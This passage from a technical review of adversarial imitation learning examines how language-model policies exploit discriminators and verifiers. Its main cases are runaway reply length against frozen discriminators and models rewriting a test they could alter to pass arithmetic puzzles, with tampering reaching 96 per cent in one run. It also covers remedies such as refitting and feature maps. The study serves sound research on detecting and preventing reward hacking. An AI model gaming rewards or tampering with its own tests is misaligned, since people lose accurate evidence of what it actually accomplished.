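They also trained policies from the original model without fine-tuning it first. With all eight features and frozen discriminators, the policies' output lengths differed from the expert's by only 92 tokens for adults and 53 for children. The AUCs stayed above 0.5, at 0.567 for adults and 0.657 for children. Refitting the discriminators gave a higher win rate against the original model (72.1 per cent compared with 67.0), but a direct comparison of the two policies showed no clear winner.

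So freezing doesn't always lead to exploitation. This may be because the original model differed from GPT-5.1 in many ways (the starting AUC was 0.831), so the discriminators could rely on large, well-measured differences. Fine-tuning had removed most of those, leaving only small differences to fit. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The results have other limits. All the demonstrations came from a language model, and human writers may differ from a policy in other ways. One model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies, although it saw each pair in both orders. A bias toward long replies in this judge would have helped the frozen run, so it can't explain that run's loss. But the researchers cut off replies at 2,048 tokens and told the judge to reject malformed output, so truncated replies may account for part of the loss. The large increase in length comes from one pair of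 training runs, and the reported confidence intervals don't cover variation between runs.

### The same comparison in distillation

Chi and colleagues found a similar failure with a discriminator that reads the whole text. They fine-tuned a small model on GPT-5-Chat's replies for one epoch, trained a discriminator on that model's outputs for two epochs, and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of training against it, the policy produced replies of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536. GPT-5-Chat's own replies averaged 329 tokens on test prompts from the same collection. When the policy and discriminator trained together, the researchers saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

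This discriminator has no named coefficients to inspect, so it may have favoured length itself or something that long replies contain more of, such as detail or headings. But the experiment shows that the failure isn't limited to a small logistic model with length as an explicit input.

Even with joint training, replies grew somewhat longer. The five models that Chi and colleagues tested averaged 322 to 345 tokens on these prompts before distillation. Afterwards they averaged 372 to 439, which is 13 to 33 per cent longer than GPT-5-Chat's replies. The researchers say the original lengths were preserved, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. For each model, they also picked the best-scoring checkpoint whose replies had an acceptable length, so the averages may understate the growth.

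Chi and colleagues also measured how many short word sequences a policy's replies shared with GPT-5-Chat's. A fine-tuned policy shared more than a policy trained with a co-trained discriminator, but GPT-4o rated the fine-tuned policy's replies lower. They conclude that fine-tuning memorises local wording, while adversarial training captures the expert's overall style. Length may explain part of the difference in overlap, because the measure falls when a reply contains many extra words, and the adversarially trained policy's replies averaged 439 tokens, compared with 319 for the fine-tuned policy's. The comparison didn't include a frozen discriminator, but it is some evidence that a co-trained one does not mainly reward copying the expert's phrases.

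### How refitting corrects the score

After the first five steps, PARED refits the discriminator before it scores each new batch. Half of the weight in each fit goes to the original data. The other half goes to policy replies from the last 30 steps and their matching demonstrations, with each step counting a tenth less than the one after it. If the policy starts writing longer replies, they enter the recent data with the label 0, and the next fit lowers the score for length.

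Refitting stopped the runaway growth in length but did not bring the policy closer to the expert. The final mean length of 648 tokens was still 22 per cent above that of the demonstrations. The combined distance between the policy and the expert on eight features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during the refitted run, even as the win rate improved. The old data may be partly responsible, because a discriminator that still trains on replies from π₀ keeps some of the reward for moving away from π₀.

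A designer can also refit the discriminator only when necessary. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses the reward −log(1−D) and, after a short warm-up, updates the discriminator only when the average reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Below that threshold, the discriminator still classifies most of the policy's output correctly, so leaving it fixed carries little risk. Damani and colleagues' rule, based on the discriminator's accuracy, works similarly.

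Another option is to restrict the policy. *ASE* (2022) reused a fixed discriminator to keep simulated characters' movements natural in new tasks. Earlier work had found that policies often exploit a fixed discriminator's quirks and move unnaturally. In *ASE*, the new policy could only choose skills for an existing controller to carry out, which largely removed the problem. A language model under a weak KL penalty has no comparable restriction, since it can still write almost any text.

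Refitting can also fail. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can converge on a new exploit that is harder to see.

### An AUC below 0.5 as a warning

An ideal discriminator fitted to the current policy never has an AUC below 0.5, because it gives higher scores to outputs that the expert writes more often relative to the policy. If a fixed discriminator's AUC stays well below 0.5, it no longer fits the current policy, and the policy is probably exploiting it. A designer can check for this by setting aside some demonstrations before training and regularly comparing their scores with those of fresh policy outputs for the same prompts. This check would have been right for both of the frozen PARED runs that included length, since the AUC fell to 0.076 in the run where length went out of control and stayed above 0.5 in the other.

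Brief dips in the discriminator's accuracy are less worrying. In a run with an ordinary co-trained discriminator, Ma and colleagues measured how often it scored the expert's reply above the policy's. The rate averaged 89 per cent but fell below half six times in 748 updates, with a low of 41 per cent.

Memorisation, which Żołna and colleagues found in their robot experiments, can also push the AUC on held-out demonstrations below 0.5. If the policy scores higher than the training demonstrations too, exploitation is more likely.

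How far the AUC falls depends on the feature. Length can grow far beyond anything in the demonstrations, so the AUC can drop almost to 0. In the example with two types of reply, the policy ends up writing only type A, which the expert also writes 80 per cent of the time. If ties count as half, the AUC falls no lower than 0.4, even though the policy has exploited the score as fully as it can.

When a reward has never trained on the policy's outputs, the change in its scores during training matters more than their level. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward learned from preferences between videos. Generated videos already scored higher than real ones before training, averaging 0.67 against 0.55. After 1,000 steps the scores were 0.78 and 0.54, and a measure of movement in the generated videos had dropped from 68 to 28. When Su and colleagues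 kept refitting the reward and also tied the generator to real videos, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero. Refitting the reward without tying the generator to real videos eventually produced almost static videos.

A high AUC doesn't show that a reward is useful. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot policy with a discriminator that was soon almost 99.8 per cent accurate. The policy succeeded on 25.4 per cent of attempts, down from 26.2 per cent before training. With a later version of the discriminator, which was about 78 per cent accurate, success stayed at 26.2 per cent. With the same discriminator recipe and a policy learning rate 25 times as high, success reached 68.8 per cent. These runs also differed in other ways, so they don't prove that the higher learning rate caused the improvement, but the discriminator's accuracy would not have predicted which policy improved.

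## What happens when the discriminator keeps learning

Retraining the discriminator removes the reward for a trick once the policy has used it, but a discriminator trained only on the latest outputs can forget earlier ones, and the policy can then return to an old trick. The discriminator can also become so good at telling policy outputs from demonstrations that it gives every policy output nearly the same score.

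### How the policy and the discriminator circle

Consider again the expert who writes type A replies 80 per cent of the time and type B replies 20 per cent. Suppose the designer refits the discriminator perfectly to the policy's current outputs, and each policy update then switches entirely to the type with the higher reward. When the policy writes only A, the ideal D is 0.44 for A and 1 for B, so the policy switches to B. D is then 1 for A and 0.17 for B, so the policy switches back. The policy never settles, even though each score is correct for the outputs used in the latest refit. With small enough steps, it could settle near 80 per cent type A.

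Tricks that the expert never uses can also return. While the policy uses one, the discriminator is trained on examples of it labelled 0 and learns to penalise it. Once the policy stops using it, new training data contains no examples of the trick to keep its score low. Later updates can raise the score by accident, and the trick works again. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

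Most of the direct evidence comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) describes a generator that puts all its samples in one region. The discriminator learns to recognise them, the generator moves to another region, and eventually the generator returns to the first. Mangalam (2021), in *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, found that the discriminator's prediction at one fixed point swung back and forth as the generator moved between two clusters. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that discriminators forget even when the real data stay the same, and forget more when the generator's successive outputs differ more.

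The usual remedy is a replay buffer, which keeps past policy outputs in the discriminator's training data with the label 0. Damani and colleagues train on a mixture of recent and older outputs, keeping only those that passed the verifier. Mangalam's method stores a few examples and adds another discriminator when the existing one starts to forget them.

A drawback of a buffer is that its old outputs no longer describe the policy. Suppose the policy started with 20 per cent type A replies and has now reached the expert's 80 per cent, but half of the discriminator's policy data still comes from the start. Type A makes up 50 per cent of that data, so the ideal log-odds score for type A is 1.39 higher than for type B. That gap is half what a frozen discriminator would leave, and it pushes the policy past the expert's 80 per cent until newer outputs dilute the old ones.

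### When the discriminator gets too far ahead

To measure saturation in GANs, *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) held a generator fixed and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The gradient reaching the generator shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates.

A language policy receives a reward instead of that gradient, but the reward can also become useless. *Neural Text Generation* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two discriminators that rank the same five sentences identically and therefore have the same AUC. The three worst sentences are garbled. One discriminator scores them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while the other scores them 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁰. If D is the reward, the second discriminator gives the policy almost no extra reward for making a garbled sentence slightly better.

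Using log D would turn the tiny scores into −23, −35 and −46, which would preserve the differences between them. Lu and colleagues describe another method that rewards each output by its rank in the batch, which would make the two discriminators equally useful here. But both methods also magnify the effect of whatever the ranking depends on. If the discriminator ranks bad outputs by their commas, the policy gets a clear reward for changing its commas.

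Training the discriminator too little also causes problems. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained an early text generator with the discriminator's score as its reinforcement-learning reward. When they updated the generator many times between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its score became misleading. Training the discriminator more made the runs steadier.

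The choice of training examples also affects this balance. In work on legged robots, *PDM* (2026) reports that some randomness in the policy's actions kept the discriminator from overfitting, but too much made the reward less informative. Balance alone does not guarantee a good reward. Sohm and colleagues trained a Klask discriminator that stayed only slightly better than guessing, yet the policy played badly.

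### Early text generators and plain likelihood training

Yu and colleagues compared SeqGAN with maximum likelihood training, which has the same objective as SFT. In one test, they trained both models on 10,000 sequences generated by a randomly initialised network, called the oracle. They then scored each model's outputs by the probability the oracle assigned to them, with more probable outputs getting lower, better scores. SeqGAN averaged 8.74 and likelihood training 9.04. The researchers also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether poems were written by people or machines. The experts judged SeqGAN's poems to be human work 54 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for likelihood training and 60 per cent for real poems.

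The oracle's score ignores variety, so a model could score well by repeating one probable sequence. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this problem in *Language GANs Falling Short* by changing the temperature of a likelihood-trained model. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, which makes outputs less varied.

| Model | Oracle's score (lower is better) |
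|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| Best adversarial generator in the comparison | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The last row has the best score, but at that temperature the model writes nearly the same sequence every time. Caccia and colleagues therefore measured quality and variety together across a range of temperatures. Likelihood-trained models beat all the generators trained by reinforcement learning at every level of variety they compared. The variety of their own adversarial model fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Its best versions had a small learning rate and a lot of likelihood training beforehand, which suggests that they did well by changing little during adversarial training.

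Lu and colleagues measured the loss of variety by how much a model's sentences overlap with one another. On news text, the overlap in five-word sequences was 0.96 for the adversarial generator TextGAN and 0.17 for likelihood training. They also report that SeqGAN tends to generate short sequences, which are easier to learn and score higher. This looks like an early case of a policy exploiting length, but they give no measurements of length.

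de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, removed the likelihood training that earlier systems relied on. The discriminator of their system, ScratchGAN, scores a sentence after every word, because early in training a score for the whole sentence would be low for every output. None of 50 runs with different random seeds collapsed. ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on a measure of overall meaning and variety, but its perplexity was 154, compared with 42. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so it favours likelihood training, which optimises prediction directly.

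ScratchGAN's discriminator also missed a surface cue. The generator produced too few short and long sentences, and the discriminator did not correct this, although de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had expected it to detect sentence length easily. Giving the discriminator each word's position brought the lengths much closer to those of real sentences. Whether a discriminator uses length can therefore depend on its design as well as on the data. Training against past generators and discriminators did no better than using a single current pair, so forgetting may not have been limiting this system.

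In TextGAIL, Wu and colleagues started both the policy and the discriminator from pretrained language models. Their discriminator compared a human text with a generated one, because the usual loss saturated quickly. To keep training stable, they also mixed human texts into the policy's training examples, starting at 30 per cent, and gave those texts a constant reward. Crowd workers preferred TextGAIL to likelihood training by 60 to 35 per cent for writing a sentence from given words, and by 61 to 23 per cent for continuing a story. There was no significant difference on two tasks without a prompt.

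Many recent systems resemble TextGAIL more than SeqGAN, because they start from pretrained models and compare answers to the same prompt. They are also used to train reasoning that the demonstrations leave out, which the early comparisons did not test. The results from 2018 and 2019 are therefore weak evidence against them. But the criticism about variety still applies to any evaluation that judges one output at a time.

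### A critic that reasons in words

Cai and colleagues published RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) in November 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. One language model serves as both the policy and the critic. As the critic, it receives a question and two final answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, but not the policy's reasoning. It reasons in words, then picks an answer or declares a tie.

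On mathematics problems, the critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Declaring a tie therefore gives the critic a higher expected reward whenever its chance of identifying the expert's answer is below 55 per cent. Without that option, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be random. In training, the rate of declared ties settled at about 70 per cent.

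The critic is prompted to pick the correct answer but is rewarded for picking the expert's. If both answers are correct and the expert always writes fractions where the policy writes decimals, the critic can still earn a reward of 1 by recognising the fractions. The final answers are short, so they can contain few such cues.

Cai and colleagues write that their policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of strategies to exploit the critic. They don't describe the strategies, which could have been changes in notation, plausible wrong answers or something else. Their evidence is a training run without the replay buffer, in which the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic's verdict was always a tie, so every policy answer earned 0.6 and GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

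To prevent this, half of the critic's prompts come from a buffer of all past policy outputs. If sampling is uniform, outputs that use a trick from only 20 of the first 1,000 steps still make up about 1 per cent of the critic's prompts.

### What removing each part did

The researchers removed one component at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems:

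| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| No pairwise comparison | 36.9% |
| No critic reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

SFT scored 35.7 per cent and training with a verifier scored 50.9 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of just under two points, so the drops from using separate models and from removing the tie option could be due to chance. The drop from removing the buffer is a little over twice its standard error if the errors are independent. Testing every version on the same problems probably makes the comparisons more precise, but the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

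The three components with the largest effects could each plausibly protect against surface cues. The buffer keeps the policy's old tricks in the training data, so the critic is penalized if it forgets them. Reasoning lets the critic check an answer instead of judging it by its appearance. Pairwise comparison cancels features that come from the question, such as a topic that calls for long answers. It does not cancel a consistent difference in style between the two answers, which may even be easier to see side by side.

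The ablations don't test these explanations, because accuracy can fall for other reasons and the researchers did not measure any surface feature. Without pairwise comparison, the policy's reward became much noisier, which could lower accuracy even if style didn't affect the critic's output at all. Without reasoning, the critic always output a tie, so the policy stopped learning, and nothing suggests that the policy learned the wrong thing. That critic could have earned an average reward above 0.55 if some surface cue had identified the expert more than 55 per cent of the time. It didn't find one, which is mild evidence that the final answers contained few usable cues.

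A more direct test would track notation and answer length in the run without the buffer, and check whether the same patterns return.

A test by Cai and colleagues gives better evidence that the mathematics critic judges correctness. The critic chose among 16 of the policy's answers in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 41.6 to 53.6 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. All 16 answers came from the policy, so recognising the expert's style could help only if answers in that style were also more likely to be correct. Some of the gain may come from the critic solving the problem again and picking the answer that matches its own.

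### Oscillation in poetry

RARO's rewards were stable in mathematics but oscillated when Cai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write poems. The validation score also fluctuated, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that the swings may reflect real ambiguity, since several styles of poem can be equally good, or may be an instability that makes the model worse for its users.

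The two readings are compatible. The demonstrations came from about 40,000 poems in many styles, so the policy could move from one style to another and be rewarded for each in turn, as in the example with types A and B. Even if all the styles were equally good, the finished model might write mostly in whichever one it had reached when training stopped. The researchers' evaluation would not reveal this, because OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the poems individually or against the expert's poem and never compared the policy's poems with one another.

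The swings in the validation score are some evidence of instability. If the policy were only moving between equally good styles, a fair judge's scores should stay fairly level. But a judge may score some styles higher than others of equal quality, so a change of style alone could move the score.

The poetry critic was also less useful for choosing among finished outputs. The same tournament raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100, and its win rate against the expert's poems stayed at 25 per cent. The critic reads whole poems, including their line lengths, punctuation and stanza shapes, whereas in mathematics it sees only a short answer. It also earns 0.5 for declaring a tie on poems, no more than it would get by guessing, so using even a slight stylistic cue to identify the source gives a higher expected reward than declaring a tie. Either difference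 could contribute to the oscillation. Raising the tie reward to 0.55 would be an easy way to test the second. To separate the two interpretations, the researchers could save the policy at several peaks and troughs, have human readers compare the poems without knowing which version wrote them, and measure whether the same line lengths and stanza shapes keep recurring.

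## Limiting what the discriminator can read

Refitting changes which cues the discriminator uses but leaves them all available. A designer can instead remove cues with a feature map, a function that reduces an output to chosen properties before the discriminator reads it. The map might delete the punctuation, keep only the final answer, or replace a story with a short summary. The discriminator then trains on the reduced versions of both the demonstrations and the policy's outputs.

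If the map makes two outputs identical, they get the same score, so the policy can't gain by changing what the map discards. In the earlier example of an expert who is always right and never uses semicolons, an ideal discriminator that reads the full text gives 0.91 to a correct answer without semicolons and 0 to a correct answer with one. If the map deletes semicolons, every correct answer scores 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, because the policy is right half the time, and every wrong answer still scores 0. The AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 because the discriminator is worse at telling the expert from the policy, but its score is a better reward because it now depends only on whether the answer is correct.

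The idea predates its use on language models. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) gave its discriminator only some features of a body's state and no actions. When those features are similar across different bodies, a simulated figure can imitate a demonstrator even if the physical parameters of the demonstrator's body are unknown.

This approach requires someone to choose which features the discriminator sees. The feature map may discard too little, so that the discriminator can still use a surface cue, or so much that it removes something the designer wanted the policy to learn.

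### The VARL reward

Damani and colleagues combine a feature map with a verifier in a method they call VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). The reward for an output y to a prompt x is

V(y) × D(φ(y), x),

where V is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, φ is the feature map, and D is the discriminator's score. They tested it on three tasks:

| Task | What the discriminator reads | What the verifier checks |
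|---|---|---|
| Story writing | A summary of the story by a language model | Whether a judge model prefers the story to a human's |
| Bug fixing | The problem, the faulty program and the repaired one | Unit tests |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | The two files that the policy returns | A test that the policy can alter |

In the last two tasks, the map removes only the policy's reasoning. The human repairs in the bug-fixing data contain no reasoning, so the discriminator could otherwise identify the policy's repairs by checking for it.

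The discriminator trains only on policy outputs that pass the verifier. If the demonstrations would pass too, the discriminator can't use correctness to tell the two sources apart and can learn only the other differences between them. Damani and colleagues use this filter because the discriminator would otherwise spend its training on obviously wrong outputs. The filter also makes the feature map more important, because the discriminator must now rely on differences in manner, which include any surface cue the map lets through.

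The average reward equals the policy's pass rate multiplied by the average score of the outputs that pass. With an ideal discriminator, that average score peaks at 1/2, when the passing outputs match the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues describe matching as secondary to correctness. This is true of any single output, since a wrong one always earns 0, but it isn't always true of the policy as a whole. A policy that passes 50 per cent of the time, with passing outputs that score 0.5 on average, earns 0.25. That is more than the 0.18 earned by a policy that passes 90 per cent of the time with an average score of 0.2.

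### Full stories and summaries

For story writing, Damani and colleagues started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 25,000 popular stories from a Reddit writing forum. VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was not the training judge. When the training judge's verdict was the only reward, the win rate was slightly higher but the stories were much less varied. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human stories, and 30 per cent were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods.

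The discriminator in that experiment read summaries of the stories, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When it read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training, as one would expect from the circling described earlier. Training was less stable and the verifier's reward was lower.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of feature maps on language, but it changed more than how visible length was to the discriminator. The summary prompt asked for at most three sentences on each of five topics, which hides a story's exact length, but it also asked about verbosity, so the summary could still reveal something about length. The prompt also asked the summariser to point out plot holes and to assess structure, emotional impact and originality, so the discriminator received another model's opinion of the story's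 quality. That model was also the judge in training, and some of the gain in the judge's reward may come from this overlap. Cutting all the full stories to the same length before the discriminator reads them would show how much of the problem came from length alone.

Summaries also require extra computation. Each training step produces 1,024 stories, and every one that beats the human story needs a summary before the discriminator can score it.

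### Small repairs that pass the tests

The bug-fixing data came from programming contests. Each of the 22,000 training examples contained a problem, a faulty Python program, unit tests and a human repair. Damani and colleagues measured edit size as the number of tokens inserted or deleted. VARL raised accuracy on 500 test programs from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping edit sizes close to those of the human repairs. Training on the unit tests alone produced similar accuracy, but the policy learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to.

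In one published example, a program stores the result of Python's in-place sort command, which returns nothing, so the list is lost. The fine-tuned model corrected a different error but not this one. The policy trained on tests alone wrote a new program, which also failed. VARL's policy moved the sort to its own line, corrected the other error, and left the rest of the program unchanged.

Damani and colleagues found that the discriminator's reward alone kept edits small but didn't improve accuracy. They conclude that correctness is hard to learn from demonstrations, since a discriminator that had learned it would have acted as a verifier. Edit size, which also matters to programmers in this task, is easy to learn because the discriminator can compare the repaired program with the faulty one. However, the discriminator could also read comments, spacing and variable names, and the study doesn't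 measure whether the policy picked up habits from those.

### A discriminator that stopped tampering

A discriminator can even make up for a faulty verifier. The arithmetic task comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The policy gets a few numbers and must use each one once to reach a given target. For example, it can make 56 from 2, 29 and 54 as 54/2 + 29. The policy returns one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can rewrite the test to accept anything. *Countdown-Code* also checks the arithmetic separately to measure exactly how often a passing solution is wrong.

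OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and it had tampered in about 1.2 per cent of those that were kept. Without fine-tuning on these demonstrations, two of eight models learned to tamper during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, several of the other six did too, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model tampered in 96 per cent of its answers. The few tampered demonstrations had introduced the models to tampering, and the reward then made it more frequent.

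Damani and colleagues used a smaller Qwen model and demonstrations, 10 per cent of which included tampering with the test. When they trained the model only on the test it could alter, the tampering rate stayed above 96 per cent, whether β, the weight of the KL penalty, was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With VARL, the tampering rate was 1 per cent, and the share of puzzles the policy actually solved rose from 20 to 60 per cent, close to the share for a policy trained on a test it could not alter. Fine-tuning alone and training on the discriminator alone both led to little tampering, but neither improved the model's arithmetic much.

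Damani and colleagues attribute the KL penalty's failure to its focus on tokens. A tampered answer can reuse most of the fine-tuned model's wording, so the penalty is small even though the behaviour is completely different. The penalty weights (β) were also very low. Suppose the fine-tuned model tampers in 1 per cent of its answers. A policy that always tampers, but is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from that model. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.046, while the reward rises from about 0.2 to 1. The penalty would have to be about 17 times as strong to cancel the gain, and it would then also limit genuine improvement. In story writing, stronger penalties kept the policy closer to human writing but limited the gain in win rate.

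Tampering was an easy cue for the discriminator, because a tampered test file differs from the original. Tampering briefly rose around step 30 of VARL's training and then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to use it to identify the policy's outputs.

More surprisingly, the policy ended up tampering less than the demonstrations. Perfect imitation would have kept the rate near 10 per cent. At VARL's final rates, about 1.6 per cent of the policy's passing answers were tampered, so an ideal discriminator would score a tampered answer 0.86 and an honest one 0.48, which would push tampering back up. This may not have happened because the replay buffer still held tampered answers from around step 30, labelled 0. Another possible reason is that a policy that has stopped tampering produces no tampered answers to reward.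 The policy's tampering may also have looked different from o4-mini's. Policies also overshoot demonstrations in length, but here the overshoot was in a direction the designers wanted.

So a discriminator's dependence on easy cues isn't always harmful. In live musical accompaniment, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* also uses a discriminator to penalise policies that exploit another reward. In both cases, most demonstrations avoid the exploit. A designer who knew that the policy could alter the test would run the original test file, so a discriminator is most useful against exploits nobody has anticipated.

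### Multiplying or adding the rewards

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the verifier's result to the discriminator's score. This made little difference in bug fixing but worked much worse in the arithmetic task. To see why, suppose the discriminator gives 0.05 to a tampered answer and 0.60 to any honest one, right or wrong.

| Answer | Verifier | Discriminator | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
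| Tampered | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Honest and wrong | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

When a policy solves 20 per cent of the puzzles, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.12 under the product, which is more than tampering gets. Under the sum, an honest attempt gets 0.80 on average, but tampering gets 1.05. The policy must solve more than 45 per cent of the puzzles before honest attempts get more than tampering under the sum, compared with about 8 per cent under the product. A policy that tampers from the start may never reach 45 per cent.

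Multiplying the discriminator's score by the verifier's lets a low score from either cancel a high score from the other. The usual argument for multiplication concerns the verifier's ability to cancel the discriminator's reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a policy whose reward added up several scores for desirable behaviour. At step 1,302 the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The proposed remedy is to reward the behaviour only when the answer is correct, because changing the weights in the sum would merely move the exploit elsewhere. In the arithmetic task the verifier could be fooled, and the discriminator's ability to cancel a false pass mattered more.

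Multiplying the rewards works only if the discriminator recognises the exploit. If it gave tampered answers 0.60 as well, tampering would again earn more than honest attempts. Adding the rewards can work when the verifier is hard to fool. Liu and colleagues, for example, added them in mathematics and got better results than with the verifier alone.

### Matching features without a discriminator

Energy-based fine-tuning also compares outputs through a feature map but has no discriminator to train. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, take a frozen copy of the language model and use its internal activity at three depths as the features. They reward the policy for bringing its average features closer to those of the reference text. For a sampled continuation ŷ and a reference y, the basic reward is

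2 φ(ŷ) · (φ(y) − average φ of the policy's other samples).

Suppose the only feature is the number of semicolons, and the reference has 10. If the policy's other samples average 20, each semicolon lowers the reward by 20. If they average 5, each semicolon raises it by 10, and if they average 10, semicolons have no effect. The reward changes direction as soon as the policy's average passes the reference count, without refitting, so it gives no incentive to overshoot. But the reward matches only averages, so it would not correct a policy that writes no semicolons in half its replies and 20 in the other half, unless other features capture the difference.

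The method does well on code. The table gives each method's best results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on programming questions with reference solutions:

| Training | Accuracy on coding benchmarks | Prediction loss on held-out reference solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 0.289 |
| Verifier | 53.5% | 0.774 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 0.207 |

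Feature matching did as well as the verifier without checking any programs, and it didn't damage the model's ability to predict human-style solutions. When the training data was raw code without tests, feature matching raised accuracy to 54.8 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent for fine-tuning.

Jelassi and colleagues call this feedback semantic, but one of their controls makes that uncertain. Giving the feature network random weights reduced performance only modestly, and a larger pretrained network was no better than the standard one. Performance fell more when they removed the step that rescales the features to keep a few correlated ones from dominating. A random network has not learned anything about meaning, although its activity still depends on the input tokens. Much of the benefit may therefore come from matching many statistics of the text at once, including surface ones. The training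 continuations were also only eight tokens long, the same as the references, so length could not become a cue, and whole replies would be a harder test.

### Limiting the amount of information

A designer can also limit how much the discriminator reads without naming specific features. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa et al., 2018) puts a noisy encoder in front of the discriminator and caps the information that can pass through it. Telling two equally common sources apart without error takes one bit, so a cap below one bit keeps the discriminator from separating them perfectly, and its score still distinguishes better outputs from worse ones. The method adjusts the penalty on information during training to keep the amount near the cap.

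Simulated human figures learned acrobatic movements from one recorded demonstration each. The bottleneck reduced the average error in joint angle from 0.74 to 0.36 radians for a backflip and from 1.31 to 0.40 for a dance. A hand-designed reward still did better, at 0.26 and 0.20. When the demonstration was a video, only the policy trained with the bottleneck learned to run. Its discriminator responded mainly to coherent patches of the image around the figure.

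The cap limits how much information gets through, regardless of content. The encoder learns to keep whatever best separates the sources, which for text could be length or punctuation. A bottleneck is therefore a good remedy for saturation but a doubtful one for surface cues. A tight bottleneck could even favour those cues, as Żołna and colleagues warned.

The choice of discriminator network also limits what the discriminator can read, but less strictly. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator FLUX.1 to imitate 13,000 images by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using three different discriminators. One, DINOv3, reads only the image, while the other two also read the prompt. *FAIL* tested each discriminator in two ways. The first passes the discriminator's gradients directly to the generator, which is possible because images are continuous. The second gives the generator only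 a reward, as would be done with a language model.

| Discriminator | Gradients: prompt following | Gradients: human preference | Reward only: prompt following | Reward only: human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 60.65 | 10.28 | 64.23 | 11.30 |
| FLUX.1 | 62.70 | 12.35 | 63.33 | 11.40 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.17 | 10.82 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

Both measures are automatic scores. The preference scores differ by about 2 points when the generator receives gradients, but by just 0.11 when it receives only a reward. Ma, Li and colleagues argue that gradients make it easier for a generator to exploit quirks in a network's features. They attribute DINOv3's weak results partly to its not seeing the prompt. But with only a reward, DINOv3 did nearly as well as the best network on prompt following, so the missing prompt can't be the whole explanation. The table stops at 400 steps, so it doesn't show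 that the reward-only runs collapsed when training continued past 450.

In the same study, adding the discriminator's signal to a fixed model of human preference raised prompt following from 61.27 to 64.27 in the reward-only setting. The preference score fell from 12.56 to 11.75, which suggests that part of the earlier score came from exploiting the preference model. Adding the two signals was enough here, perhaps because no simple trick could earn the full preference score the way tampering earned the full score on the test.

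### Is choosing features the same problem again?

One objection to using a feature map is that designers still have to specify part of what they want when they choose the features, and they use demonstrations because they can't specify it. The eight-feature discriminator supports this objection, because its designers included length, and the frozen version failed until they removed that feature.

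A statistical rule cannot easily choose what the discriminator should read. One such rule is to train the map to remove everything that reveals the source of an output. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of the problem. The expert reaches a target and stays there, while the untrained agent does not. Reaching the target therefore reveals the source, so a map that removed all such information would also remove the goal.

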